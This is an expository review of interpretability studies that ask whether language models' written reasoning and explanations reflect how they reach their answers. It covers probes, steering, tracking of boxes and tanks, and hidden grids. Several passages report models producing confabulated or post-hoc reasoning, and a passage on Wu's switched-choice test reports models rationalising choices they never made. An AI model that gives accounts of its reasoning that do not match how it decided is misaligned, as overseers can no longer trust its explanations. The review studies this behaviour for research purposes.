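The addition case concerns one model and a few prompts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a more general pattern: does a model settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning? They used five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, and four kinds of yes-or-no question:

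- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence contain one, such as a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone?
- **Logical deduction:** given how three books stand in relation to each other, is the black book the leftmost?
- **Social judgement:** is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- **Sports:** is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written a word. For each layer they averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

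w = μ_yes − μ_no

This is a *difference-of-means* probe. It scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between w and the question's activations x, and a high score predicts yes. Each task had 500 questions for building the probe and 500 for testing it. The researchers randomly assigned yes and no to options A and B so that a probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

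The table gives the models' average accuracy and the range of the probes' scores across the five models. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random yes case above a random no case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 |
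| Social judgement | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the reasoning hardly helped. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 cases that each model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Substituting reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed more answers, including over half of those about anachronisms in every model, so the text can override even an answer that forms early.

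Next they tested whether the models use the direction the probe had found, by steering with a multiple of w at every word the model wrote:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which changes about half of its yes-or-no answers. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

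When steering made a model answer wrongly, its reasoning tended to fail in one of two ways. In *confabulation*, the model generates false premises that support the new answer. On one sports question, the unsteered model wrote a true premise about Lionel Messi and answered correctly. When steered with α = 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered that the sentence was plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises stay true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

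Models also confabulated about facts in the prompt. In one puzzle, Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada. A steered model reversed their order, which made its answer that Ada came first seem correct. If the second view is right, we would expect a model explaining a wrong answer about the tanks to do the same.

Cox and colleagues argue that such well-chosen false premises show that steering leaves the ability to reason intact, but that holds for only some of the cases. They had another language model classify the steered texts. Of 200 randomly sampled texts, 108 had both false premises and an invalid conclusion, 47 had only false premises, and 40 had only an invalid conclusion. The classifier labeled the other 5 sound, presumably by mistake. Texts with both faults became more common as steering got stronger, which suggests that some of the effect was ordinary damage to the model.

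The researchers themselves raise a second problem. They kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. That would explain how a model could write correct reasoning about limes and then contradict it, even if it hadn't committed to an answer earlier. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer, but did not try it. They also think w may stand for something more general than "my answer is yes", such as "impossible", the word most strongly associated with the anachronism probe in several of the models.

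### Why tracking a system may be different

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task most like the tanks, because both require the model to combine several stated facts to reach one that the text does not state. An iPhone at Iwo Jima, by contrast, can be recognized as an anachronism from a few words. Cox and colleagues infer that on logical deduction the model works out much of the answer while writing its reasoning. If so, it should have to work out even more while writing about the tanks, because the levels change with every valve, while the three books in the deduction task stay where they are.

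The figures only partly support this. Reasoning helped almost as much with sports as with logical deduction, yet the sports probes were much better. Among the five models, the larger Gemma gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction and also had the best probe score there (0.88). The smallest Gemma gained nothing and had the worst score. A weak probe may sometimes mean only that the model is bad at the task.

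Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both trained to reason at length before answering. At each point in the reasoning, they compared how well a probe could predict the final answer from the model's activations with how well another language model could predict it from the text. If the probe predicts the answer much better, the model is writing out reasoning for an answer it already has. Their measure compares how fast the two predictions improve, and a value near 0 means they improve at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions that take several steps. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

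However, how hard a question is depends on the model. In the DeepSeek family, probes could find the answers to the general-knowledge questions earlier in larger models, which fits what Lanham and colleagues found with addition. A small model may need written reasoning to handle a description with three tanks and three valve openings, and a current model may not. A test of the second view would therefore need systems that range from easy to hard.

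Even on a problem with several steps, a model can write correct reasoning after it has settled on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model gave its answer a probability of 0.97 after the first step. It then correctly worked out the average speeds of five runners in ten more steps, during which the probability never moved by more than 0.03. In another example, where a reader would also find good reasoning, the model wrote the key derivation for the minimum of an algebraic expression while the answer's probability was still 0, and the probability reached 1 only when the model stated the result.

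It isn't clear how far the steering result extends to models trained to reason. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe scored well only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with decisions about whether to call an outside tool such as a search engine. In some cases a probe could detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the changed decision.

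### Explanations requested after the answer

All of these experiments except the addition case concern reasoning that comes before the answer. Cutting that reasoning short is a useful test because the reasoning can affect the answer. The same test is uninformative for an explanation requested afterwards, because the answer has already been written. Such an explanation is necessarily post hoc in time, but it is still an open question whether the model writes it using the same internal values that led to the answer.

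One way to test this view is to ask a model to explain a choice it didn't make, since its explanation can't be a report of what produced that choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models choose the better of two responses to a user and give their reasons, then thanked each model for choosing the other response and asked it to elaborate. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first called response A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being thanked for choosing it.

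Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the others between 4.1% and 33%. But their original reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Four models accepted the false choice significantly more often under this condition, while six still detected the switch nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the switch by checking it against their earlier text, and that others judge the two responses again.

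Models were easier to fool when their original preference was weak, and which of two responses is better is partly a matter of taste, whereas the question about the tanks has a right answer. The equivalent test would replace the model's "2 litres" with "4 litres" and ask for an explanation. A model that only fits its explanation to the answer should write something like "valve 2 opened twice and moved 2 litres each time", or say that B started with 4 litres. A model might instead object that C holds only 2 litres. That would show that it can work out the levels when asked, but not that it had kept track of them before.

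## The view that the state is assembled only when it is asked for

On the third view, the model works out the state of the tanks only when it needs it to answer a question. As it reads that the operator opens valve 2, then valve 1, then valve 2 again, it represents each event at the words that describe it, but keeps no running record of the tanks. When it reaches a question about C, it combines the relevant events to work out C's level. If the user then wants an explanation, the model goes back to the description and works out whatever the explanation needs, such as B's level when valve 2 was first opened. If nobody asks about A, the model may never represent A's final level.

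An explanation of this kind is based on real tracking of the system, so it isn't a rationalisation. But the tracking happens late and covers only part of the system, so it differs from the standing representation that the first view describes.

The way transformers work makes this view plausible. Attention can still read the vectors at all the earlier words when a question arrives, so a model loses little by waiting until then to work out the state. Keeping a running record also uses up layers. To decide whether valve 2 works the second time, the model needs B's level after valve 1. If it computes that level at layer 10, later words can read it only from layer 11 on. A model that makes its updates one at a time needs at least one more layer for each, so it will run out of layers if the list of valve openings is long enough.

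### Seven boxes

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used short texts about seven boxes. In one text, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, a clock and a jar in Box 2, and so on. Then the watch goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and a correct model continues with the peach, the watch and the apple. The researchers worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on computer code, and repeated the probing on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

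They trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the":

- **Global probes** predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, if any.
- **Local probes** predict whether an object is in the box that the question asks about.
- **Mention probes** predict only whether the text mentions the object.

If the model had kept a running record of all the boxes, the global probes should do well. In CodeLlama-13B, they stayed below 0.3 on objects that the text mentions, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes came close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the vector encodes the other objects but not which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

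A record could still be spread over earlier words, with each operation updating the contents of the box it names. The researchers therefore also probed at the box number in each operation. The table compares that position with two positions in the question.

| Where the probe reads (CodeLlama-13B) | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Objects in the box that it finds | Objects it reports that are really there |
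|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first column is misleading because most of the mentioned objects are not in any given box, so a probe can score well by predicting "absent". The other two columns show that the contents become readable mainly at the last word, and even there the reading is far from complete. The researchers read the first two positions only at the last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

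A model might instead apply the operations at the last word, one per layer or group of layers. Earlier layers would then represent Box 1 as holding only the peach, somewhat later layers the peach and the watch, and the final layers all three objects. Probes for the earlier contents should peak in earlier layers than probes for the final contents. But both peaked in about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

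One objection is that CodeLlama-13B is bad at this task, and a model that loses track of the boxes can't have a good record of them. With the prompt used for probing, it never named the exact contents more than 28.5% of the time, even leaving out empty boxes. The objection is weaker against the layer-by-layer test, which used only texts that the model got right. It is also weaker against Llama-3.1-70B, which is better at the task but was still right only 26% to 56% of the time with this prompt.

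### How objects enter and leave a box

Tang and colleagues then traced what happens to "Put the watch into Box 1". They found four groups of attention heads, the units that move information between words, which work in sequence:

1. At "Box 1" in the operation, the first group records the position of the watch among the objects.
2. At "Box 1" in the question, the second group looks back to the earlier "Box 1" and picks up that position.
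3. At the final "the", the third group collects the position from the question.
4. The last group uses it to find the watch in the text and makes "watch" a likely next word.

This is much like the lookback in the restaurant stories. The model finds the peach, which was in Box 1 from the start, in a similar way but with partly different heads. It doesn't add the watch to a stored list of what Box 1 contains. It combines the peach and the watch only because it looks for both when answering the question.

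Removing an object is harder to handle this way, because the word "jar" stays in the text after the jar has left the box. The model appears to attach a *remove tag* to "jar" in the operation, which later makes the word less likely as an answer. A probe could read this tag at both "jar" and the box number, but the model named the jar again only when the researchers erased the tag at "jar". So the tag the model uses marks the jar as removed without specifying which box it was removed from.

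In the original texts each object occurs only once, so a tag of this kind always gives the right answer. The researchers wrote new texts in which it should fail. In one, Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds another pill and a jar. After an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, the model has to state what is in Box 3, which still holds its own pill. CodeLlama-13B left the pill out 56% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 27% of the time. Erasing the tag at a single layer restored the pill to the answer in 73% and 74% of these failures, respectively. This is good evidence for the tag, because the researchers predicted the mistake from the mechanism and then largely reversed it.

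Erasing the tag worked less well when the text removed a peach from one box and then put it into another. CodeLlama-13B left the peach out 62% of the time, and erasing the tag fixed only 24% of those cases, probably because the model also needs information about which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B failed only 1% of the time, so it must use some information about order, which a tag that only marks the peach as gone cannot provide.

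The boxes task also makes it easier for a model to wait until it is asked, because every right answer is a word in the text, whereas B's level of 5 litres has to be calculated. However, a model can postpone arithmetic too, not just retrieval. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, kept a model from doing any calculation specific to the problem until its late layers, and then allowed it only at the last word. The model still did many mental arithmetic tasks accurately.

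### Tasks that become active just before they are needed

Something similar happens when a model has to infer what task it is doing. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 models a few examples of a task, such as answering "true" with "false" for antonyms. They then copied the activations from the colon just before the next answer into a prompt without examples. If the model then produced antonyms, the copied activations carried the task in a form the model could use.

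For 12 of 14 simple tasks, copying activations from prompts with more examples restored more of the model's ability. Copying them from other formatting marks in the same prompt, such as the line break before the answer, mostly restored nothing, even though a probe could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these positions. The task can therefore be decoded through most of the prompt, but this information has no effect at most words and becomes usable just before the model has to answer. When an answer had several parts that called for different tasks, the colon carried only the first task, and usable representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their parts.

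This supports the third view mainly by analogy, because "find the antonym" is a fixed instruction, while the level of a tank changes. The two tasks that transferred badly involved counting colours or fruits among three words, which the researchers suggest needs more state tracking. They also copied only one vector at one layer, so they would have missed a representation spread over several words.

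### Reading the state after every sentence

A recent result in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) seems to contradict the result with the boxes. The paper uses stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, a reader has to infer that the football is now in the garden too. One of Liu's decoders recovered the objects' locations with 98.1% accuracy from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of each sentence, which looks very much like evidence that the model keeps a running record of where things are.

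This decoder, however, did much of the tracking itself. It first estimated where each person was and who held each object, using the activations to detect when these changed. It carried its estimates forward from sentence to sentence, then applied the fixed rule that an object is wherever its holder is and stays put when nobody holds it. A linear probe trained to read an object's location directly from the activations reached only 42.0%, and a more elaborate direct decoder reached 51.5%. Liu also ran the structured decoder on the vectors for the words of each sentence before the language model had processed them. It scored 98.5%, slightly better than with the model's activations.

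So the findings don't conflict. The high score shows that each sentence contains enough information for a decoder to track the story, but Liu says it doesn't show that the model does so. The low scores for direct reading are closer to what Tang and colleagues measured, and are consistent with their results.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) poses more of a challenge to this view. Its experiments used histories in which objects swap places, and replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a different history. The model then gave the other history's location for the affected object. It still reported the text of the last swap correctly in all 48 histories, and it misplaced an untouched object in at most 3 of 48. A model that worked everything out from the text should have been harder to mislead while it could still read that text. The model seems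 to have represented the locations separately from the text, at least for short histories.

Behaviour alone is less helpful, because a model could correctly report where an object ended up either by keeping a record or by looking up the object's last move when the question comes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested two models with about 70 billion parameters on natural stories with up to four moving objects. Both were nearly always right about where an object ended up, so the failures with boxes do not mean that such models track objects badly in general.

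Inconsistent answers are more suggestive of this view. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses stories in which one character moves an item and another may or may not see it. The character who moves the item always knows where it is, but a 13-billion-parameter model's answers about that character changed with what the other character knew and with the use of verbs such as "thinks". We would expect this if the model assembled each answer from cues in the text, but a persistent, muddled picture of the scene could also produce it.

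### Working out the state in writing

The experiments so far concern states that a model assembles without writing them down, but it can also write them out. If it writes "B now holds 5 litres", those words become part of its input, and it can use the level from the first layer on when it computes the next step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of computation it can carry out between points that people can read, such as written words. If tracking a system takes a longer chain than that, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text.

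Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers on abstract systems with 60 possible states. Models that wrote down the state after every operation could follow sequences a hundred times longer than their number of layers, while transformers that didn't write the states failed as the sequences grew. In the models that wrote the states, most of the neurons in the last layer responded to combinations of previous state and operation that lead to one particular next state. These models were trained only on this task, so the results show what writing makes possible, not what a general model does when asked to explain.

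Evidence from simple arithmetic suggests that language models often work out intermediate values only as they write their answers. In problems where a depends on b, an earlier study found that probes could recover b only 50.5% of the time before the model started writing, compared with 95% to 100% within the written steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this again and found no evidence of b before the writing began.

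What the model writes also affects what it does next. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that changing an intermediate value in the written steps changes the result, while deleting words that don't carry such values does little harm. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) edited the activations at the word for the current state in two systems with eight states each. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one system and 91% in the other. This is stronger evidence than a changed final answer, because the edit supplied a state and the model still had to compute the result of the next move.

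Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often relied less on their written reasoning. But *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more when tracking letters that swap places between four boxes. The tasks may explain the difference. A large model can answer many ordinary questions without writing anything, but it may need written steps for these problems, the longest of which had 24 swaps.

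The most detailed study of this kind is *Computation, Not Memory*, by Mouseli and Moayedi (2026). Two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally a message announced that a file's lock had been switched, without giving its new setting. The full history stayed in view, so the models could always work out which files were locked. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned in writing before each action, the figure was 1.4% to 2.3%. It was just as low when the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning from the prompt, so the improvement came from reasoning afresh each time.

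Mouseli and Moayedi tested what the reasoning contributed by varying the text just before the command in 400 saved situations. The table gives the share of attempts that hit a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning about a different history | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
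| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The result with the dots shows that extra room to compute isn't enough. The result with the correct table is more surprising, because the simplest version of the written view implies that the table should have had the same effect as the reasoning. Apparently the model also uses the reasoning to work out what the state means for the next action. A further test fits this explanation. Given reasoning written for a history in which a locked file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so with its own reasoning. Changing only the statements about the lock altered the move in just one case, so the model followed the plan in the text more than the description of the state.

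Without reasoning, the two models also struggled to say what the state was. Qwen3-8B's answers about a lock were almost perfect when the last setting in the text was still correct, but tended to give the old setting when the lock had since changed. Activation patching showed that answers about the lock depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while the choice of command depended more on the rest of the history. A model can therefore assemble one state to answer a question about a file and act on a different one. Its explanation of an answer might also rest on a state that it did not use to produce the answer.

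### When asking for reasons changes the answer

If a model works things out as it explains them, asking for the explanation first should sometimes change the answer. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* They asked three models to play American residents with a given party and housing situation, and to choose how strongly they would support affordable housing two miles or an eighth of a mile from home. In matched runs, the models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a short reason, or a reason followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one given without a reason.

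| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The first column is the baseline. A reason written after the choice cannot have affected it, so the differences in that column must come from the changed instructions or from chance, since the models picked their words partly at random. Writing the reason first adds only about nine percentage points for Phi-4, whose baseline is high, but it has a large effect on the other two models. Those two models' choices also became less supportive on average, and all three models mentioned distance more often when the reason came first. Writing about how close the building would be may have given its closeness more weight in the choice.

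*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for an explanation shifted many models' choices between risky options, but the choices of more than half of the models trained to reason stayed stable.

A changed opinion about housing doesn't show that the model worked anything out, because there is no right answer, but a changed answer about the tanks could. A model that has to answer at once might take the shortcut and answer 4 litres. If it has to explain first, it may write down B's level after each step, work out that the first opening did nothing, and arrive at 2. If it answers 4 and then explains, the third view allows the explanation to give the correct levels and contradict the answer. A model that only rationalises should not produce such an explanation.

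## Whether an encoded structure is put to use

On the first view, the encoded structure of a system helps produce both the answer and the explanation. The second view is compatible with the model encoding that structure, as long as the structure has no effect on the explanation as the model writes it. Much of the evidence on this point comes from a task in which the model must infer a structure that the prompt never describes.

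### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour above, below, left or right and writing down each word they reached. They gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, only this list to continue, and counted any neighbour of the last word as correct. The words had appeared in the model's training data but their grid positions had not, so the model could learn the grid only from the list.

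The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 words of the walk. Using principal component analysis, they plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the walk was long enough, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. This is *in-context representation learning*, in which the activations for familiar words take on a structure that comes only from the prompt. The old meanings can remain alongside it. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two directions of greatest variation still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

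Plots can mislead, so they also measured the match with *Dirichlet energy*:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors, but it is also zero when every word has the same vector, in which case the vectors don't encode the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues therefore divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words. They also measure *distance correlation*, the correlation between the distance separating two words in the activations and the number of steps between them on the grid.

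As a tiny example, take four words in a row, apple–car–bird–water, and pretend that each activation is a single number.

| | apple | car | bird | water | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14/20 = 0.70 | −0.2 |

In the first row, the three neighbouring pairs each differ by 1, so their squared differences sum to 3. All six pairs give 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 20. In the scrambled row, the neighbours give 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the total is still 20. Across random orders, the neighbours' sum divided by the total averages 0.5, because three of the six pairs are neighbours.

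### A map that copying would also produce

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions started to improve quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They also shifted a word's activations along the first two directions to the position of another word on the map. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, or 68% when they shifted the activations along three directions. With control interventions, this happened 16% or 17% of the time. They call the causal link strong but incomplete.

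*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, a model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple". In a random walk, whatever followed a word before must be its neighbour, so this rule gives right answers without any map. Transformers are known to carry out the rule with two kinds of attention head. *Previous-token heads* add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and *induction heads* use that information to find what came after earlier occurrences of the current word.

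Normally the model gave valid neighbours a total probability of about 0.90. Switching off 32 random heads reduced this to about 0.85, while switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. Switching off the four strongest induction heads reduced it to about 0.60. With the 32 strongest induction heads off, it fell to about 0.40, yet the plot still showed the grid.

Arditi also shows how previous-token heads could produce the map as a by-product. Suppose each word starts with a random vector e_i, and the heads mix in the average of its neighbours:

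ẽ_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

Suppose the starting vectors for the row of four words have equal length and are at right angles, as random vectors with many dimensions nearly are. Every pair is then equally far apart, and the normalised energy is 0.5. After one round of mixing, the squared distances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5 between neighbours, and 2.5, 2.5 and 4 between the other pairs. The energy drops to 2/11, or 0.18, and the distance correlation is 0.97. That is almost as good as the perfect row in the table, although the mixing rule makes no predictions.

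The toy model doesn't account for real heads transforming what they copy, or for the grid becoming visible only late even though the heads work from the first words of the walk. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) develops a fuller mathematical theory of how the graph gets into the activations.

The model does seem to make some use of the map, however. When Ransome removed three directions that carried the grid (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, 2026), the probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. The loss from removing the grid directions roughly added to the loss from switching off the two strongest copying heads, so the two effects seem to be at least partly separate.

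Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, likewise conclude that copying and a represented structure work side by side. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring, and found both shapes in the activations along separate directions. Adding the difference between the two to the activations in ring prompts moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while control directions had almost no effect. They also patched activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt at the last word. In late layers, this raised the probability of grid neighbours that had never followed each other in the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these late activations already contain most of the next prediction, which the model could have produced by copying from the grid prompt.

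A similar problem affects a result in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* by Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026). On a 36-word grid, a 27-billion-parameter model predicted a five-word test walk about equally well whether or not that exact walk had appeared earlier. They take this as evidence that the model does not rely on copying alone. But they excluded only runs of four or more test words from the earlier text, so the model could still have copied the walk one step at a time.

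### Asking for something other than the next word

A model can continue the walk by copying, so continuing it is a poor test of whether the model uses the grid. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the grid for anything else. They studied four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

Their first experiment changed the task only slightly. In the *prefilled* condition, the walk was in the model's own half-written reply, and the model continued it. In the *instruction* condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled to in the instruction condition. Worse maps do not explain the difference, since both measures were about the same in the two conditions and, if anything,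 slightly better in the instruction condition. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 words did not help.

So performance differed greatly even though the two maps were equally good. This also fits Arditi's account, because copying depends on matching the current word, and in the instruction condition the formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer.

In the second experiment, *adaptive world modelling*, the walk is followed by pairs of words that fit an unstated rule, such as "two steps down". The model then has to complete a pair for a new word. In one grid "wing" is two squares below "city", so the answer for "city" is "wing". The two words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer from there as it could for "one step down". For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score about a third on the grids and just over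 half on the lines.

The open models did badly, scoring at best about 40% on the four-by-four grid for both the one-step and the two-step rule. Even that may overstate how much they used the grid. Only eight pairs are two steps apart in the right direction, and together they use each of the 16 words once. The prompt includes six of these pairs and the first word of a seventh, which leaves three words. A model that guessed among those three would score 33% without using any word's position.

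Lepori and colleagues also found that the activations for words in the example pairs matched the grid less well than the activations for the same words in the walk.

### Inferring a structure and being told it

A model could also fail this task because it can't work out the rule from a few pairs. To check, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a plain list of which word was at which coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, and some open models got more than 75% on the four-by-four grid for both rules, so working out the rule was not the main obstacle.

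The contrast was sharper in models that reason at length in writing. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the open models, especially on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt stated the grid outright, the two Gemini models tested reached ceiling accuracy. When asked only to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the grading did not check whether they knew where each word belonged. Telling frontier models the grid's size and that the pairs linked positions on it helped, but they still made mistakes.

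These models are from 2025, so their scores are little evidence of what the best reasoning models can do now. The difference between inferring and being told matters more here. The description of the tanks states how each valve works, just as the list of coordinates states where each word is, so failure on a hidden grid doesn't show that a model would fail to use the valve rules. The hidden grid is more comparable to facts about the tanks that the description leaves out, such as that C must stay empty until valve 1 has opened.

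Answering correctly when the coordinates are stated also does not show that the model has a map. It could look up the coordinates of "city", add two to the row, and search the list for the word at the new position. This would use the description correctly, but the model would assemble only the part of the grid that the question requires, as the third view predicts.

### What worked demonstrations change

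The failures of the open models also turned out to depend on the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put complete solved problems in front of the test problem. Each demonstration had its own walk, its own example pairs and a correct answer. Most of their tests kept the same shape of grid throughout but assigned fruit names to different positions each time, so the model could not copy an answer from one grid to another. (Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations with the same words in the same places, and their models still did poorly.)

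Matsutani and colleagues tested nine models on a two-step rule with up to 32 demonstrations and five shapes, including a grid whose edges wrap around. Demonstrations improved accuracy across the models, and in the three Qwen3 models they helped even when their shapes differed from the test problem's. GPT-6.1-Terra, an OpenAI model, did best, passing 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations and its written reasoning switched off. A model can therefore do this task much better than Lepori and colleagues' results suggested, without writing out the grid first.

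The demonstrations didn't do this by improving the model's map. In the open models, probes could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the energy of the words in the walk hardly changed. But the map moved to different directions in the activations, so a probe trained with demonstrations did badly without them. The words in the example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the weaker match to the grid, also came to match it better. At the last word of the prompt, the middle and later layers also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the pairs.

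To test whether the models used the map more, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encoded it. As a matched control, they erased random directions. The table shows how much each erasure reduced the log-probability of the right answer on the four-by-four grid.

| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random erased, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random erased, 16 demonstrations |
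|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether demonstrations changed the gap in damage between erasing the map and the control intervention. Without demonstrations, erasing the map in Qwen3-4B did 0.104 less damage than the control, and with them it did 0.054 more, a change of 0.158. The change was positive in all 15 combinations of model and shape, and statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the models use the map more, though still only partially.

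The table makes this conclusion look less secure. For Qwen3-4B, erasing the map did slightly less damage with demonstrations than without. The gap between the two interventions changed because the random one became much less harmful, as it did in all 15 combinations. Erasing the map became more harmful in only eight. If demonstrations made a model rely much more on its map, erasing the map should do more damage, and often it didn't. The conclusion could still be right if demonstrations make the model more robust in general, but not to losing the map, because it now relies on it.

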